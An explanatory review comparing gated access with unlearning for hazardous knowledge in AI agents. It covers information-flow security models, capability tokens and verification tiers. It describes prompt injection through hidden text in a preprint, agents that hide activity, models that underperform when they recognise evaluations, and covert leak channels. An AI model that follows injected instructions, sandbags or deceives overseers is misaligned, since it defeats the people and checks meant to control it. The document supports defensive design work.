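# Gated access to hazardous knowledge for AI agents, compared with unlearning

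## Hazardous knowledge in AI agents and two ways to withhold it

Large language models learn from large collections of text, and some of what they learn could materially help someone cause mass harm. This hazardous knowledge includes parts of advanced virology and parts of software exploitation, which is the use of flaws in a program to break in. Much of it is dual-use, meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful applications. A vaccine laboratory, for example, needs much of the same virology as a weapons programme. Developers have two broad ways to keep such knowledge from the wrong people. They can leave it in the system and release it only to users and agents that pass a check, which is called gating. They can also keep the knowledge out of the model, either by changing the model after training (unlearning) or by leaving the relevant material out of the training data (data filtering).

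Developers already withhold hazardous knowledge in both ways, by restricting access to it and by keeping it out of the model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, came without the cyber safeguards. Developers of specialised biology models, which anyone can usually download, have mostly filtered the training data instead. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) call data filtering the safeguard of choice for these models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that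 infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants.

A question about dual-use knowledge rarely reveals how the answer will be used. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. An immunologist and someone planning harm might ask this in the same words, so a system that sees only the words must refuse both or answer both. Gated access is meant to avoid this problem by finding out who is asking. Unlearning removes the knowledge for everyone, including the immunologist. That loss is a large part of why Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, doubt that unlearning can be a complete answer in fields like biology and cybersecurity.

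### Where an agent's knowledge sits

A language model has knowledge in its weights and in its context. The weights are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Most of this adjustment happens in pretraining, a long run over a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later run on chosen examples, and it can add knowledge as well as change behaviour. The context is the text the model receives at run time, including the user's question, documents, search results, and notes from earlier steps.

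Unlearning and data filtering affect only a model's weights, so the model may still be able to use hazardous information that it reads in its context. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without the documents that their filter had flagged for dual-use biology. They then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question twice, with and without the abstract in the context. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, even though they had not learned the facts in training.

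This is a weakness in a model that anyone can download. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it can be useful in a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer could keep dual-use material in a separate database and connect it only for trusted users. The two approaches can therefore be combined, with the knowledge removed from the model and access to the database gated.

Two common safeguards, refusal training and classifiers, leave hazardous knowledge in the model. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of harmful requests being refused. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), which argues that developers should treat limits on ability as a goal separate from alignment with human values, classes this as suppression. The model has learned not to show knowledge it still has, and a clever prompt or more fine-tuning may bring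 it back. Classifiers are separate models that can block requests (input classifiers) or stop answers before they reach the user (output classifiers). According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update to the classifiers cut biology-related diversions to a weaker model by about 85% in testing, though questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the classifiers. Such classifiers detect only the topic, so gated access also requires a check on who is asking. Without that check, they block immunologists along with everyone else.

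Controlling hazardous knowledge is harder when the model is an agent. A chatbot replies to a message, and a person then decides what to do with the reply. An agent works through many steps with tools, files or memory. It reads pages its user never saw, and may run code, send messages or publish a document before anyone checks. Knowledge can therefore enter its context from sources the developer did not choose, and leave by routes other than the chat window. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of an agent with access to a bank account, where a single misuse of the tool is a disaster regardless of where the mistake began. For such cases, they want rules outside the model that hold whatever the model does.

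### Two meanings of "capability"

The literature on this subject comes from two fields that use the word "capability" differently. In AI research it means something a system can do, such as finding flaws in software. In computer security it means an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and authorises its use. For example, a program can open a file only if it holds such a reference to that file.

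The two senses of "capability" are easy to confuse. In AI, removing a capability means altering the model, with uncertain results, while in security it means revoking a permission, which can be quick and leaves the model's abilities unchanged. Here, "dangerous capability" means a harmful ability, and "capability token" means the security object.

### Four threats

**A malicious user** requests access in the ordinary way and lies about the purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, someone wanted help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more harmful, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report. Grant applications are routine scientific paperwork, so judging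 requests by their appearance can miss this kind of misuse. A gate also has to cover every route to the hazardous knowledge. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports a gap in coverage that the company had disclosed in its own risk report.

**Someone with a copy of the weights**, whether from an open release or a theft, can delete the classifiers and fine-tune away the refusals, so gating offers no protection. Removing the knowledge offers some, but perhaps not much. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models without viral proteins, then measured the cost of restoring the lost performance by fine-tuning. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the computing cost at most about $80. They estimate that undoing the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' language models would cost less than $100, although those models resisted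 fine-tuning far longer than models with other safeguards. At these prices, the remaining obstacles are suitable training data and the skill to use it, either of which an attacker may lack.

**An agent misled by text it reads** can do harm even when its user is honest. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the agent treats them as if they came from its user. Many developers try to prevent this with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. Siddiqui and colleagues consider system prompts easy to bypass in this way because models do not reliably rank one source of instructions above another. Vetting the user does not help, because the attacker acts through the user's legitimate clearance.

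**An agent may itself behave badly** without any attacker, by pursuing an aim that nobody gave it or hiding what it is doing. In automated tests, Anthropic found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5. However, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated, and that a model which recognises a test of its abilities may underperform on it. Good behaviour in a test may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems for giving an agent more access.

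### The WMDP benchmark

Researchers usually measure a model's hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues published it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) as a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, which leaves 1,987 on cybersecurity. Testers usually give the model each question without worked examples and record which of the four answer letters it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on average.

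The questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge, covering material next to the dangerous information or leading up to it, so that the published test wouldn't serve as a manual. Experts flagged questions that seemed too sensitive, and two more experts checked every question in biology and chemistry. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as a result and used them as a private test. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on the private and public sets, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions reflect scores on the more sensitive ones, at least for a model of that size and that form of unlearning.

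A high score is limited evidence of hazardous capability, partly because models can guess some answers without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the biology part. When they dropped every question that three other models could guess from the options alone, 868 of the 1,273 remained. Current models also score close to the ceiling. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports scores of 90.0% for biology, 85.3% for chemistry and 90.1% for cybersecurity with production safeguards switched off. xAI still judged that the model offers only limited help to a trained person. Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone can download, scored 86.4% on biology in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*.

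Knowing facts is also different from being able to carry out a plan. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a multiple-choice test with four options does not directly measure the operational ability to misuse chemistry. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds the same gap in biology, where models score near the maximum on tests of information, but their measured help with a whole process from start to finish remains low and uncertain.

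Unlearning aims for a low WMDP score, but a model may hold knowledge that it does not show. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a reduced score does not demonstrate complete or robust removal. The standard test also puts only the question in the context, so it measures what is in the weights and reveals almost nothing about an agent with a library and a search tool. It cannot test whether a gate works either. WMDP is therefore a reasonable first check on removal but a poor way to compare unlearning with gating.

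### Three layers of control

Siddiqui and colleagues sort the methods for limiting what a model can do by where they act.

- Data: the developer chooses what the model learns from. Filtering belongs here. It has to catch nearly every document that teaches the unwanted ability, and if it misses too many, the remedy is to train again.
- Training: the developer changes the weights or the model's internal activity, as in unlearning and refusal training. These methods can work from an incomplete set of examples, but further fine-tuning can reverse them.
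- The deployed system: filters, monitors and access rules surround the model. Some of these rules can give firm guarantees, which the other two layers cannot. Anyone who has the weights can simply run the model without them.

Gating takes place in the deployed system, while removal takes place in the other two layers. An intermediate approach uses all three. The developer trains the model so that the hazardous knowledge collects in a small set of weights, and can then remove those weights. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run can then yield two models, one with the dangerous ability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else.

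Siddiqui and colleagues want hard limits that apply in every context. Taken literally, that rules out gating, which makes the answer depend on who asks. Wybitul argues nearly the reverse, that for a large grey zone of questions, whether an answer does harm depends on who is asking and why. They disagree less than this suggests, because they have different material in mind. The position paper's example of something to forbid outright is detailed operational guidance on making human pathogens deadlier, while Wybitul's example of a grey-zone question is the one about antibodies. A developer could sensibly deny the first to everyone and put the second behind a check. The hard cases lie in between, where real researchers need information that would also give an attacker much of what they need.

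### A running example

Suppose a biosecurity laboratory has passed an AI provider's vetting under a scheme like Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life scientists models with more permissive biology safeguards. The laboratory runs a literature agent that searches journals, reads internal files, keeps notes from one session to the next and answers questions from staff.

The agent uses a document store that the provider also runs for other customers. Each document is labeled with its sensitivity level and the compartments it belongs to. The laboratory is cleared for the "virology" compartment but not for "cyber", where the provider keeps reports on unfixed software flaws. Computer security has formal tools for this kind of arrangement, including a lattice, which orders the labels, and noninterference, the property that protected material does not affect what an uncleared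 person sees.

The agent also writes a summary of new research every Friday and posts it on the laboratory's public website.

With gating, the model may contain extensive knowledge of virology and hacking, and the provider relies on checks to decide what reaches the staff and what reaches the website. Removal takes both subjects out of the model's weights, so the staff lose access to them, except for any virology supplied through the document store.

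The agent is exposed to all four threats. A member of staff could lie about a project. Someone could copy the model's weights from the provider. A preprint that the agent reads on Thursday could contain hidden instructions about what to post on Friday. The agent could also put something in the summary that nobody asked for. Even if none of this happens, the agent writes for the public on Friday after a week of reading restricted virology, and its notes are full of that material.

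## Formal models of clearance and information flow

The literature agent's Friday summary raises a problem that the US Air Force faced in the early 1970s. It wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, but nobody could vouch for every program they ran. The researchers it funded restricted what a program could read and where it could then write, and made little attempt to judge whether the program was trustworthy. This approach suits language models fairly well because nobody can yet confirm what a model will do by inspecting it line by line.

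### Two rules for reading and writing

In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) described a computer as a collection of subjects and objects. Subjects are running programs, which act for users, and objects are things like files. Each has a label made up of a level, such as confidential or secret, and a set of categories (the laboratory's "compartments") for the projects it concerns. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. A person with secret clearance and no categories therefore cannot open a merely confidential file in the virology category.

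The finished model has two rules:

- The simple security property: a subject may read an object only if the subject's clearance dominates the object's label.
- The \*-property, pronounced "star property": a subject may write to an object only if the object's label dominates the subject's current level.

People often shorten these rules to "no read up, no write down". A program's current level is the level at which it is working. This can be lower than the program's clearance, but it must dominate the label of everything the program has open for reading. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restates the rules in modern notation and points out that the second rule binds only untrusted subjects.

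The first rule is what most people expect of a clearance system. The second looks odd, because it stops a highly cleared program from writing an ordinary public document, and the 1973 report did without it. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974), a later volume in the same series, explains the reasoning. Suppose a program has a secret file open for reading and a public file open for writing. It might copy the secret material into the public file, which would still be labeled public. The first rule relies on labels, so it would then let anyone read the secret. The system cannot tell in advance whether the program will copy anything, so it has to stop the program from having both files open in this way.

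Bell adds that the rule also catches mistakes, such as a bug that puts data in the wrong place. This is useful for the literature agent, which could include a restricted detail in its summary even without an attacker or bad intent.

Under the rules, a program may add to a file that it has no right to read, as long as the file's label is high enough. Rushby's version separates this "append" access from full write access, which includes reading and is possible only when the file's label equals the program's current level.

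### Denning's lattice

Bell and LaPadula's rules deal with programs and the files they have open. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) extended the idea to any path that information takes, down to single variables inside a program. The model has a set of labels, a relation → and an operation ⊕. A → B means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B, and A ⊕ B is the label of anything computed from two inputs labelled A and B.

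Denning derived the structure of the labels from what it means for information to flow:

- Information may always flow to a place with the same label. If A → B and B → C, then A → C, because otherwise a program could do in two steps what it may not do in one. If two labels may flow into each other, they are really one label. These three conditions make the relation a partial order. It is partial because some pairs of labels, such as virology and cyber at the same level, may not flow in either direction.
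- Each ingredient may flow to the label of the mixture: A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B.
- If A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C. A place that may receive each of two items may also receive anything computed from both.

The last two conditions make A ⊕ B the lowest label that dominates both A and B, called their join. If the set of labels is finite and has a lowest label, the labels form a lattice, in which every two labels have a join and a highest label below both. For labels made of levels and categories, the join takes the higher of the two levels and the union of the categories. A program may send a value computed from several inputs to a destination only if information labeled with the join of all the input labels may flow there.

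The third condition matters a lot for hazardous knowledge. It implies that two public papers always yield a public result, even if together they reveal something that neither reveals alone. Aggregation is exactly the case where this fails, and the lattice does not catch it unless someone gives the ingredients higher labels beforehand. (The Chinese Wall model, in which what people have already read limits what they may read next, deals with a related problem.)

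### The literature agent's label

Suppose the provider's document store uses two levels, public and restricted, and two compartments, virology and cyber. That makes eight possible labels. The laboratory's clearance is (restricted, {virology}), and the agent inherits it.

On Monday the agent starts with an empty context and the label (public, {}). It reads a paper from the store labelled (restricted, {virology}), which the first rule permits. It then reads a public paper labelled (public, {}). Its label is now the join of the two:

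(restricted, {virology}) ⊕ (public, {}) = (restricted, {virology})

Reading the public paper did not change the agent's label, and reading the papers in the other order would have produced the same label. The agent may now write only to places whose label dominates (restricted, {virology}).

| Destination | Label | May the agent write there? |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a staff member with virology clearance | (restricted, {virology}) | Yes |
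| The agent's own notes | (restricted, {virology}) | Yes |
| Archive for the provider's security team | (restricted, {virology, cyber}) | Yes, though the agent cannot read it back |
| The provider's queue for software flaws | (restricted, {cyber}) | No, the virology compartment is missing |
| Email to a contractor with no compartments | (restricted, {}) | No, for the same reason |
| The laboratory's public website | (public, {}) | No |
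| A search on a public journal's website | (public, {}) | No |

The website is off limits even if every sentence of the Friday summary comes from the public paper, because the rule depends on what the agent has read. Deciding which parts of the summary the restricted paper influenced would require a separate judgement.

The last row would probably annoy the staff most. A search request is a message to someone else's computer, so it counts as writing. An agent that has read restricted material could include some of it in a query, deliberately or not. Under a strict reading of the rules, the agent has to do its public searches before it opens anything restricted, or leave them to another agent that has seen nothing restricted.

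Information can also move without being copied. Denning calls direct transfers, such as copying, explicit flows and contrasts them with implicit flows, where information passes through a conditional branch. If a program sets b to zero only when a is zero, b may reveal something about a even though a was never copied into b. This is true even on runs where the program leaves b unchanged.

Denning gives a short program by the computer scientist J. S. Fenton that defeats a system which raises labels only when something is written. The program starts with a secret value a, which is true or false, and two public variables, b and c, which are both false. It makes c true if a is false, then makes b true if c is still false.

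- If a is true, the program skips the first step, so c stays false and keeps its public label. The second step then makes b true, and b is public too.
- If a is false, the first step makes c true and c takes the secret label. The program skips the second step, so b stays false and public.

Either way b ends up equal to a, with a public label, and the leak comes from the step that was skipped. The literature agent could leak information in a similar way by leaving a virus family out of its summary whenever a restricted paper discusses it. Denning's remedy was to analyse the program beforehand and raise the label of everything a branch might have changed, whether or not the branch ran. These methods are hard to apply to agents partly because a language model has no such list of branches to analyse.

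Changing a label can also leak information. If raising a file's label hides it from a less cleared user, that user can learn something from its disappearance. Denning also argues that a system can't let all labels float upwards, because an uncleared user could then gain clearance by opening a top secret file. Some labels have to stay fixed, including those of most users and, in the running example, the website's label.

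### Biba's rules for integrity

Secrecy labels do not protect against the preprint with hidden instructions, because the preprint is public and any agent may read it. Kenneth Biba's integrity model, also from the 1970s, addresses this kind of threat by reversing both rules. Its labels indicate how far a source can be trusted. A subject may read only at or above its own integrity level and write only at or below it, so untrusted material cannot affect trusted material.

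In its strict form, this would stop a trusted agent from reading unvetted preprints, which makes it of little use for a literature agent. Biba also described a variant in which a subject's integrity level drops to that of the least trusted material it has read. An agent that had read an unvetted preprint could no longer post to the official website. When this variant is combined with the secrecy rules, reading tends to limit where the agent can write in two ways, by raising its secrecy label and lowering its integrity level.

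### Noninterference

A program can obey both of Bell and LaPadula's rules and still leak. Rushby describes a method that other researchers credited to P. S. Tasker of the Mitre Corporation, where Bell and LaPadula had worked on the model:

1. A program working at a high level reads a secret.
2. It opens some files from a fixed set of low files and leaves the others closed. The pattern encodes the secret.
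3. It closes the secret file and lowers its current level, as the rules permit.
4. It checks which of the low files it has open, and so recovers the secret.
5. It writes the secret into a low file.

With eight files, each round carries eight bits, enough for one letter of text. The trick works because the system's own table of open files has no label, and the model's restrictions apply only to the objects that someone thought to include in it.

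Bell and LaPadula had proved a "Basic Security Theorem", which is roughly that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every step preserves security. The theorem is true of nearly any rule that one can check state by state, so it is no evidence that their rules capture what security means, although some people took it as such. Rushby recounts that the computer scientist John McLean proved essentially the same theorem for a model with the second rule reversed, so that programs could move information only from high to low.

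Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, started from the result they wanted instead. They asked whether one group's actions make any difference to what another group sees. Their definition uses an ordinary state machine. Users issue commands, each command may change the state, and each user sees some output. Let w be a history, meaning a finite sequence of commands, each marked with the user who gave it. Let out(u, w) be what user u sees after the history w. Let purge(G, w) be the same history with every command from the group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with another group H if

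out(u, w) = out(u, purge(G, w)) for every history w and every user u in H.

Under this definition, nobody in H can tell whether the people in G have done anything. The restriction is one-way, so H may still affect what G sees, just as public papers may inform restricted work.

In the running example, let G be the provider's cyber analysts, who upload reports on unfixed software flaws, and let H be the laboratory. Suppose an analyst uploads a report and the laboratory then searches the store for "sequencing software". The purged history contains only the search. Noninterference requires the search to return the same results under the full and purged histories.

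A yes/no access check guarantees much less. It stops the laboratory from opening the report, but the search page might still display "1 result hidden", or the new report might change the order of the other results. Someone who knows which software the laboratory uses could infer from the hidden result that the software has an unfixed flaw. In a similar example from Goguen and Meseguer, a file does not exist at the start, and the commands that create and change it must not interfere with a user. The system must then always tell that user that the file does not exist, because a reply of "access denied" would reveal that it does.

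Noninterference covers every possible sequence of commands, so it holds against users who cooperate and against tricks nobody has thought of. One can also apply it to training data by deleting documents instead of commands and checking whether the trained model behaves the same.

The older rules remain useful as a way of achieving noninterference. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, proved that a system with fixed labels satisfies it if the system enforces the two rules and meets three further conditions:

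- What a user sees depends only on objects that the user may read.
- When a command changes an object, the new value depends only on objects that the user giving the command may read.
- A command changes only objects that its user may write to.

Tasker's method does not work against such a system, because nobody can change the access table. For systems where the table can change, Rushby advises separately verifying each command that changes it.

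The guarantee covers only the outputs included in the model. If "output" includes the text of the search results but not how long the search took, a delay can carry information without violating the definition. Such covert channels are the subject of Butler Lampson's confinement problem, which asks how to stop a service from leaking its customers' data. Goguen and Meseguer also exclude user authentication and what people can infer from information they are allowed to have, both of which are important for gating.

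### Capability tokens and the confused deputy

Labels suit broad policies, but they are an imprecise way to decide which particular files a program needs. One common method is the access control list, which records who may use each file. Saltzer's *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics* describes its use in Multics, an influential time-sharing system. Whenever a program requests a file, the system looks up the program's user on that file's list.

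In 1966, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed that each running computation hold a list of capability tokens, which the operating system protects. A program can use only the tokens it began with, those it gets by creating objects, and those that other programs pass to it.

Tokens make it easier to follow the principle of least privilege, under which each program has only the permissions its current task requires. To answer a question about a single paper, the literature agent might receive one token for reading that paper and another for replying to the person who asked. During that task, it could not post on the website or search the rest of the store, even if a document contained instructions to do so.

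Norm Hardy gave the best-known argument for tokens in a 1988 article on the "confused deputy". A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The system's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the system checked only the compiler's permission.

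The compiler was acting for two parties, and nothing in the request showed whose authority it should use. With tokens, the user would have had to pass the compiler a token that both identified the output file and gave permission to write to it. The user had no such token for the billing file.

An agent that follows instructions hidden in a preprint is a confused deputy in much the same sense, since it uses the laboratory's authority to carry out a stranger's request. Tokens help here only if the agent receives them task by task. If it always carries tokens for both the virology folder and the website, it can still misuse them together, because it already has the access it needs to follow the hidden instructions.

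### Can tokens enforce the write rule?

A system that enforces the write rule must work out who may eventually get access to what, which is hard because programs can pass tokens to each other. Denning cites a result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that, for a general model of access rights, whether a right can leak to a given program may be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question in every case.

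Earl Boebert argued in 1984 that an unmodified capability machine could not enforce it. The argument needs only two programs, one low and one high:

1. The low program holds a token for reading and writing a low file. This is legitimate, since program and file have the same label.
2. It stores a copy of that token in the low file.
3. The high program reads the low file, as the first rule permits, and picks up the token.
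4. The high program uses the token to write secret data into the low file.

The machine accepts every use of a token in this sequence because it checks only whether a program has a token, not whether the program should have it. Boebert concluded that the hardware needed an additional mechanism that took account of labels.

Mark Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro replied in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that the attack works on the machine Boebert described, but that not all capability systems are like it. The third step works only if permission to read data from a file is also permission to take tokens out of it. In the systems they defended, which they called object-capability systems, data and tokens are different kinds of thing. A program can pass a token only over a connection that allows tokens to pass, and it must already hold a token for that connection. The system can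 therefore let the high program read the low file's data without letting it collect any tokens, which stops the attack at step three.

The disagreement depends on whether a program can obtain authority by reading data. Boebert is right if it can. If the system keeps data and authority separate, Miller, Yee and Shapiro are right that tokens can enforce the write rule, provided that whoever sets up the initial tokens leaves no path for data to flow from high to low.

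This dispute matters in practice for language-model agents because many of their credentials are text. An access key or a secret web link is a string of characters that works for anyone who has it, so an agent that reads a document containing one acquires it, as in Boebert's machine. A provider can avoid this by keeping the real credentials in the software that carries out the agent's tool calls. The model then sees only a nickname, such as "notes file", which is useless anywhere else.

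### Who labels the data

All of these models take the labels as given. In Denning's scheme for checking programs before they run, the programmer has to declare a label for everything the program uses. If a label is wrong, the system will enforce the wrong policy even if it works correctly. For example, a preprint containing a dangerous method may enter the document store labeled as public because it came from a public website, and none of the rules above would prevent this.

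Directories can need labels too, which is easy to overlook. Bell gives the example of a file whose name is secret. The directory that lists the file then contains a secret, so it needs a suitable label. In the document store, a title like "Unfixed flaw in hospital infusion pumps" would show an attacker where to look, so the provider has to protect the index as well as the reports.

### Who may declassify

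Under strict rules, the Friday summary could never go on the website if it drew on anything restricted. Someone therefore needs the power to declassify, which means deliberately lowering a label.

Bell's version of the model handles this with trusted subjects, which are exempt from the write rule. A subject qualifies only if someone has demonstrated that it will not mix information in the way the rule is meant to prevent. Goguen and Meseguer thought even this was unnecessarily dangerous, because the exemption lets the trusted part of the system do anything. They wanted a precise policy for what each trusted part may do, and a proof that the system follows it.

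Rushby's 1992 report shows how to express such a policy. Information may flow from restricted to a downgrader, and from the downgrader to public, but never directly from restricted to public. This flow relation is not transitive. Ordinary noninterference is too strict for it because it would forbid the restricted side from affecting the public side at all. Rushby adopts a fix from Haigh and Young, which deletes only those restricted actions that no downgrader action follows. The remaining restricted actions may affect the public side because their information had a chance to pass through the downgrader.

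If the laboratory's biosafety officer is the downgrader, a proof of this kind could establish that restricted information reaches the website only through the officer, but not that the officer makes good decisions. Rushby treats the downgrader's task as a separate problem, and for hazardous knowledge it is most of the problem. Every week, the officer has to recognise a dangerous detail in a fluent summary, perhaps one written by an agent that has learned which drafts get approved.

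The approval must also apply to the text that is posted. Rushby's 1986 note describes a trusted program that copies one file to another with the same label. During the copying, a second program raises the first file's label and adds more sensitive material, which the trusted program then copies into the lower file without approval. The remedy is to forbid changes to the label of a file in use. The equivalent for the laboratory is to tie the officer's approval to the exact wording of the summary, so that the agent cannot revise it between approval and posting.

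### Label creep

Without declassification, labels only go up. Denning describes systems such as ADEPT-50, in which a running program's label is the join of the labels of every file it has opened, so it never falls. Information can reach the highest label from anywhere but cannot leave it. Over time, material collects near the top, which is called label creep.

This would affect the literature agent almost at once. After it opens a single restricted paper on Monday, its notes carry the label (restricted, {virology}). If it loads those notes the next Monday, it starts the week with that label before reading anything. Unless somebody intervenes, it can never post another summary, even in a week when it reads only public papers.

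The laboratory could run a second agent that sees only public papers and has its own notes. That agent could post freely, but it would not know which public papers matter most to the laboratory's restricted work. The first agent could not tell it, because a reading list based on restricted material takes the restricted label. Alternatively, the laboratory could send more and more drafts to the biosafety officer. This keeps the first agent useful, but an officer with a long queue of mostly harmless drafts will probably read each one less carefully.

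The same difficulty is more serious for the weights. A model's weights are computed from its training data, so under Denning's rule their label is the join of the labels of all the training documents. If the provider labelled the documents that teach virology and hacking as it labels similar material in the store, the weights would have the label (restricted, {virology, cyber}), the highest of the eight. Every answer depends on the weights and would therefore have the same label, so even the laboratory's own staff could not receive a reply.

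Nobody runs a language model this way. A provider that gates a knowledgeable model is in effect treating the model and its filters as a trusted subject that will keep hazardous knowledge out of ordinary answers. Bell required a demonstration that a subject would not mix sensitive and ordinary information before it could be trusted. Data filtering and unlearning try to avoid the need for that demonstration by producing weights that qualify for a lower label.

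## The case for verified access tiers

Supporters of gating prefer to restrict access to a model's hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, because they think the harm in an answer often depends on who asks and why. Wybitul calls such questions grey-zone requests. A provider can't tell who is asking or why from the question or the model's weights, so if it judges by the text alone, it will refuse some immunologists (over-refusal) and answer some attackers (under-refusal).

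Some systems look for the missing context elsewhere in the conversation, but the user supplies that context, and anyone can claim to work at a vaccine laboratory. Refusal training and classifiers both have this weakness. Wybitul proposes getting the context from something harder to fake, such as an identity document, an employer or a professional certificate.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) makes a similar argument about hacking. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company conceded that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of its strongest cyber model. Its generally available models therefore block most cyber work, including a lot of legitimate work, and the access tiers are a way to let defenders do that legitimate work.

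### Wybitul's framework

Under Wybitul's proposal, the system refuses grey-zone requests by default, and users can earn access to particular subjects.

The provider starts by sorting sensitive knowledge into content categories, each with a subject and a level of risk. Existing schemes such as biosafety levels can help, but they mostly classify whole organisms or compounds, which is too coarse. Wybitul suggests that experts split work with a dangerous pathogen into components, such as procuring it, growing it, purifying it and running the specialised equipment, then rate each component by how often it serves harmless and harmful ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent, since it lists the precursors of controlled compounds as well as the compounds themselves. This method may not separate some harmful projects from harmless work, because ordinary researchers may need every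 component.

The provider then chooses a check for each category. In Wybitul's example, basic biology needs no check, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR need proof of identity, and the question about viral surface proteins needs a biosafety certification. An identity check costs less than $2 per user and happens once. A passport is no evidence of good intentions, so the check mainly deters misuse and leaves a trail for investigators. A certification is somewhat better evidence, because some authority has already judged the holder fit to handle dangerous material.

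While the model writes an answer, the system classifies the output and looks up whether the user has passed the check for that category. Wybitul considers three ways to do the classifying:

- Separate models for different clearances would be the most robust, because the forbidden knowledge is absent from the model an uncleared user gets. The provider might have to maintain dozens of them.
- A single model could keep each subject in its own expert module, so that switching on the module reveals the subject. Nobody had built this when Wybitul proposed it.
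- Ordinary output classifiers already exist and are quick to update. To keep answers fast, providers sometimes make them less capable than the model they watch, and attackers can exploit the difference.

The response depends on the risk and on how sure the classifier is. If the match is clear, the system refuses and tells the user which verification check would give access. If the match is doubtful, it might write an answer but log it and send it for safety review before the user sees it. It could also tighten limits on users who repeatedly violate the rules. Anthropic's products already do something like this. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, cyber requests that Claude Opus 5 blocks go to the older Opus 4.8, and members of Anthropic's verification programme can get a version of Opus 5 with looser restrictions.

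Wybitul argues that the framework can reduce over-refusals but not increase them. If the provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, an honest user is either refused, as before, or gets an answer. The argument holds for honest users, but it extends to safety only if the checks stop nearly all attackers, because an attacker who passes also gets an answer that nobody could get before.

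Under-refusals are harder to fix, because the provider has to verify users before giving them knowledge that people now get freely. This protects against an attacker who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions, which works well when the system answers each grey-zone question without verifying the user.

### The estimate of friction

Wybitul considers how much a gate would inconvenience people by imagining a badly calibrated one that demands verification for every question about pathogens. It would affect about 0.85% of queries. For comparison, Wybitul notes that one existing set of classifiers mistakenly refuses harmless queries at a rate of around 0.5%.

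The figure comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset of one million anonymised conversations that Anthropic grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the shares of all topics whose names contained a fragment such as "virus", "bacteria", "genom", "immune" or "infect", and dropped topics containing "nutri", "agric" and a few other fragments that produced false matches. A similar count for biology of any kind gave 2.98%.

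Wybitul treats 0.85% as an upper bound, but it is a rough one. The search matched topic names, so it would miss a question about viruses in a conversation filed under another topic. The fragment "neuro" brings in plenty of harmless neuroscience, while no fragment matches "vaccine" or "epidemic". More importantly, the conversations came only from the Free and Pro versions of Anthropic's chat service. They exclude companies and laboratories that connect their own software to the model, where most professional virology probably happens.

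An average also doesn't show how unevenly the gate would affect people. Most would never encounter it, while a virologist would encounter it on the first day. That is tolerable if verification works and is needed only once, but it is a serious obstacle if the virologist can't pass. Almost every query from the biosecurity laboratory's literature agent would trigger such a gate, so the relevant number for the laboratory is how long approval takes. The estimate covers only biology, and a gate on software exploitation could easily interrupt many more people because the subject is close to ordinary programming.

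### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is the most detailed scheme in use. Since 6 October 2026 it has had three access tiers, which *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out as follows.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
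| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
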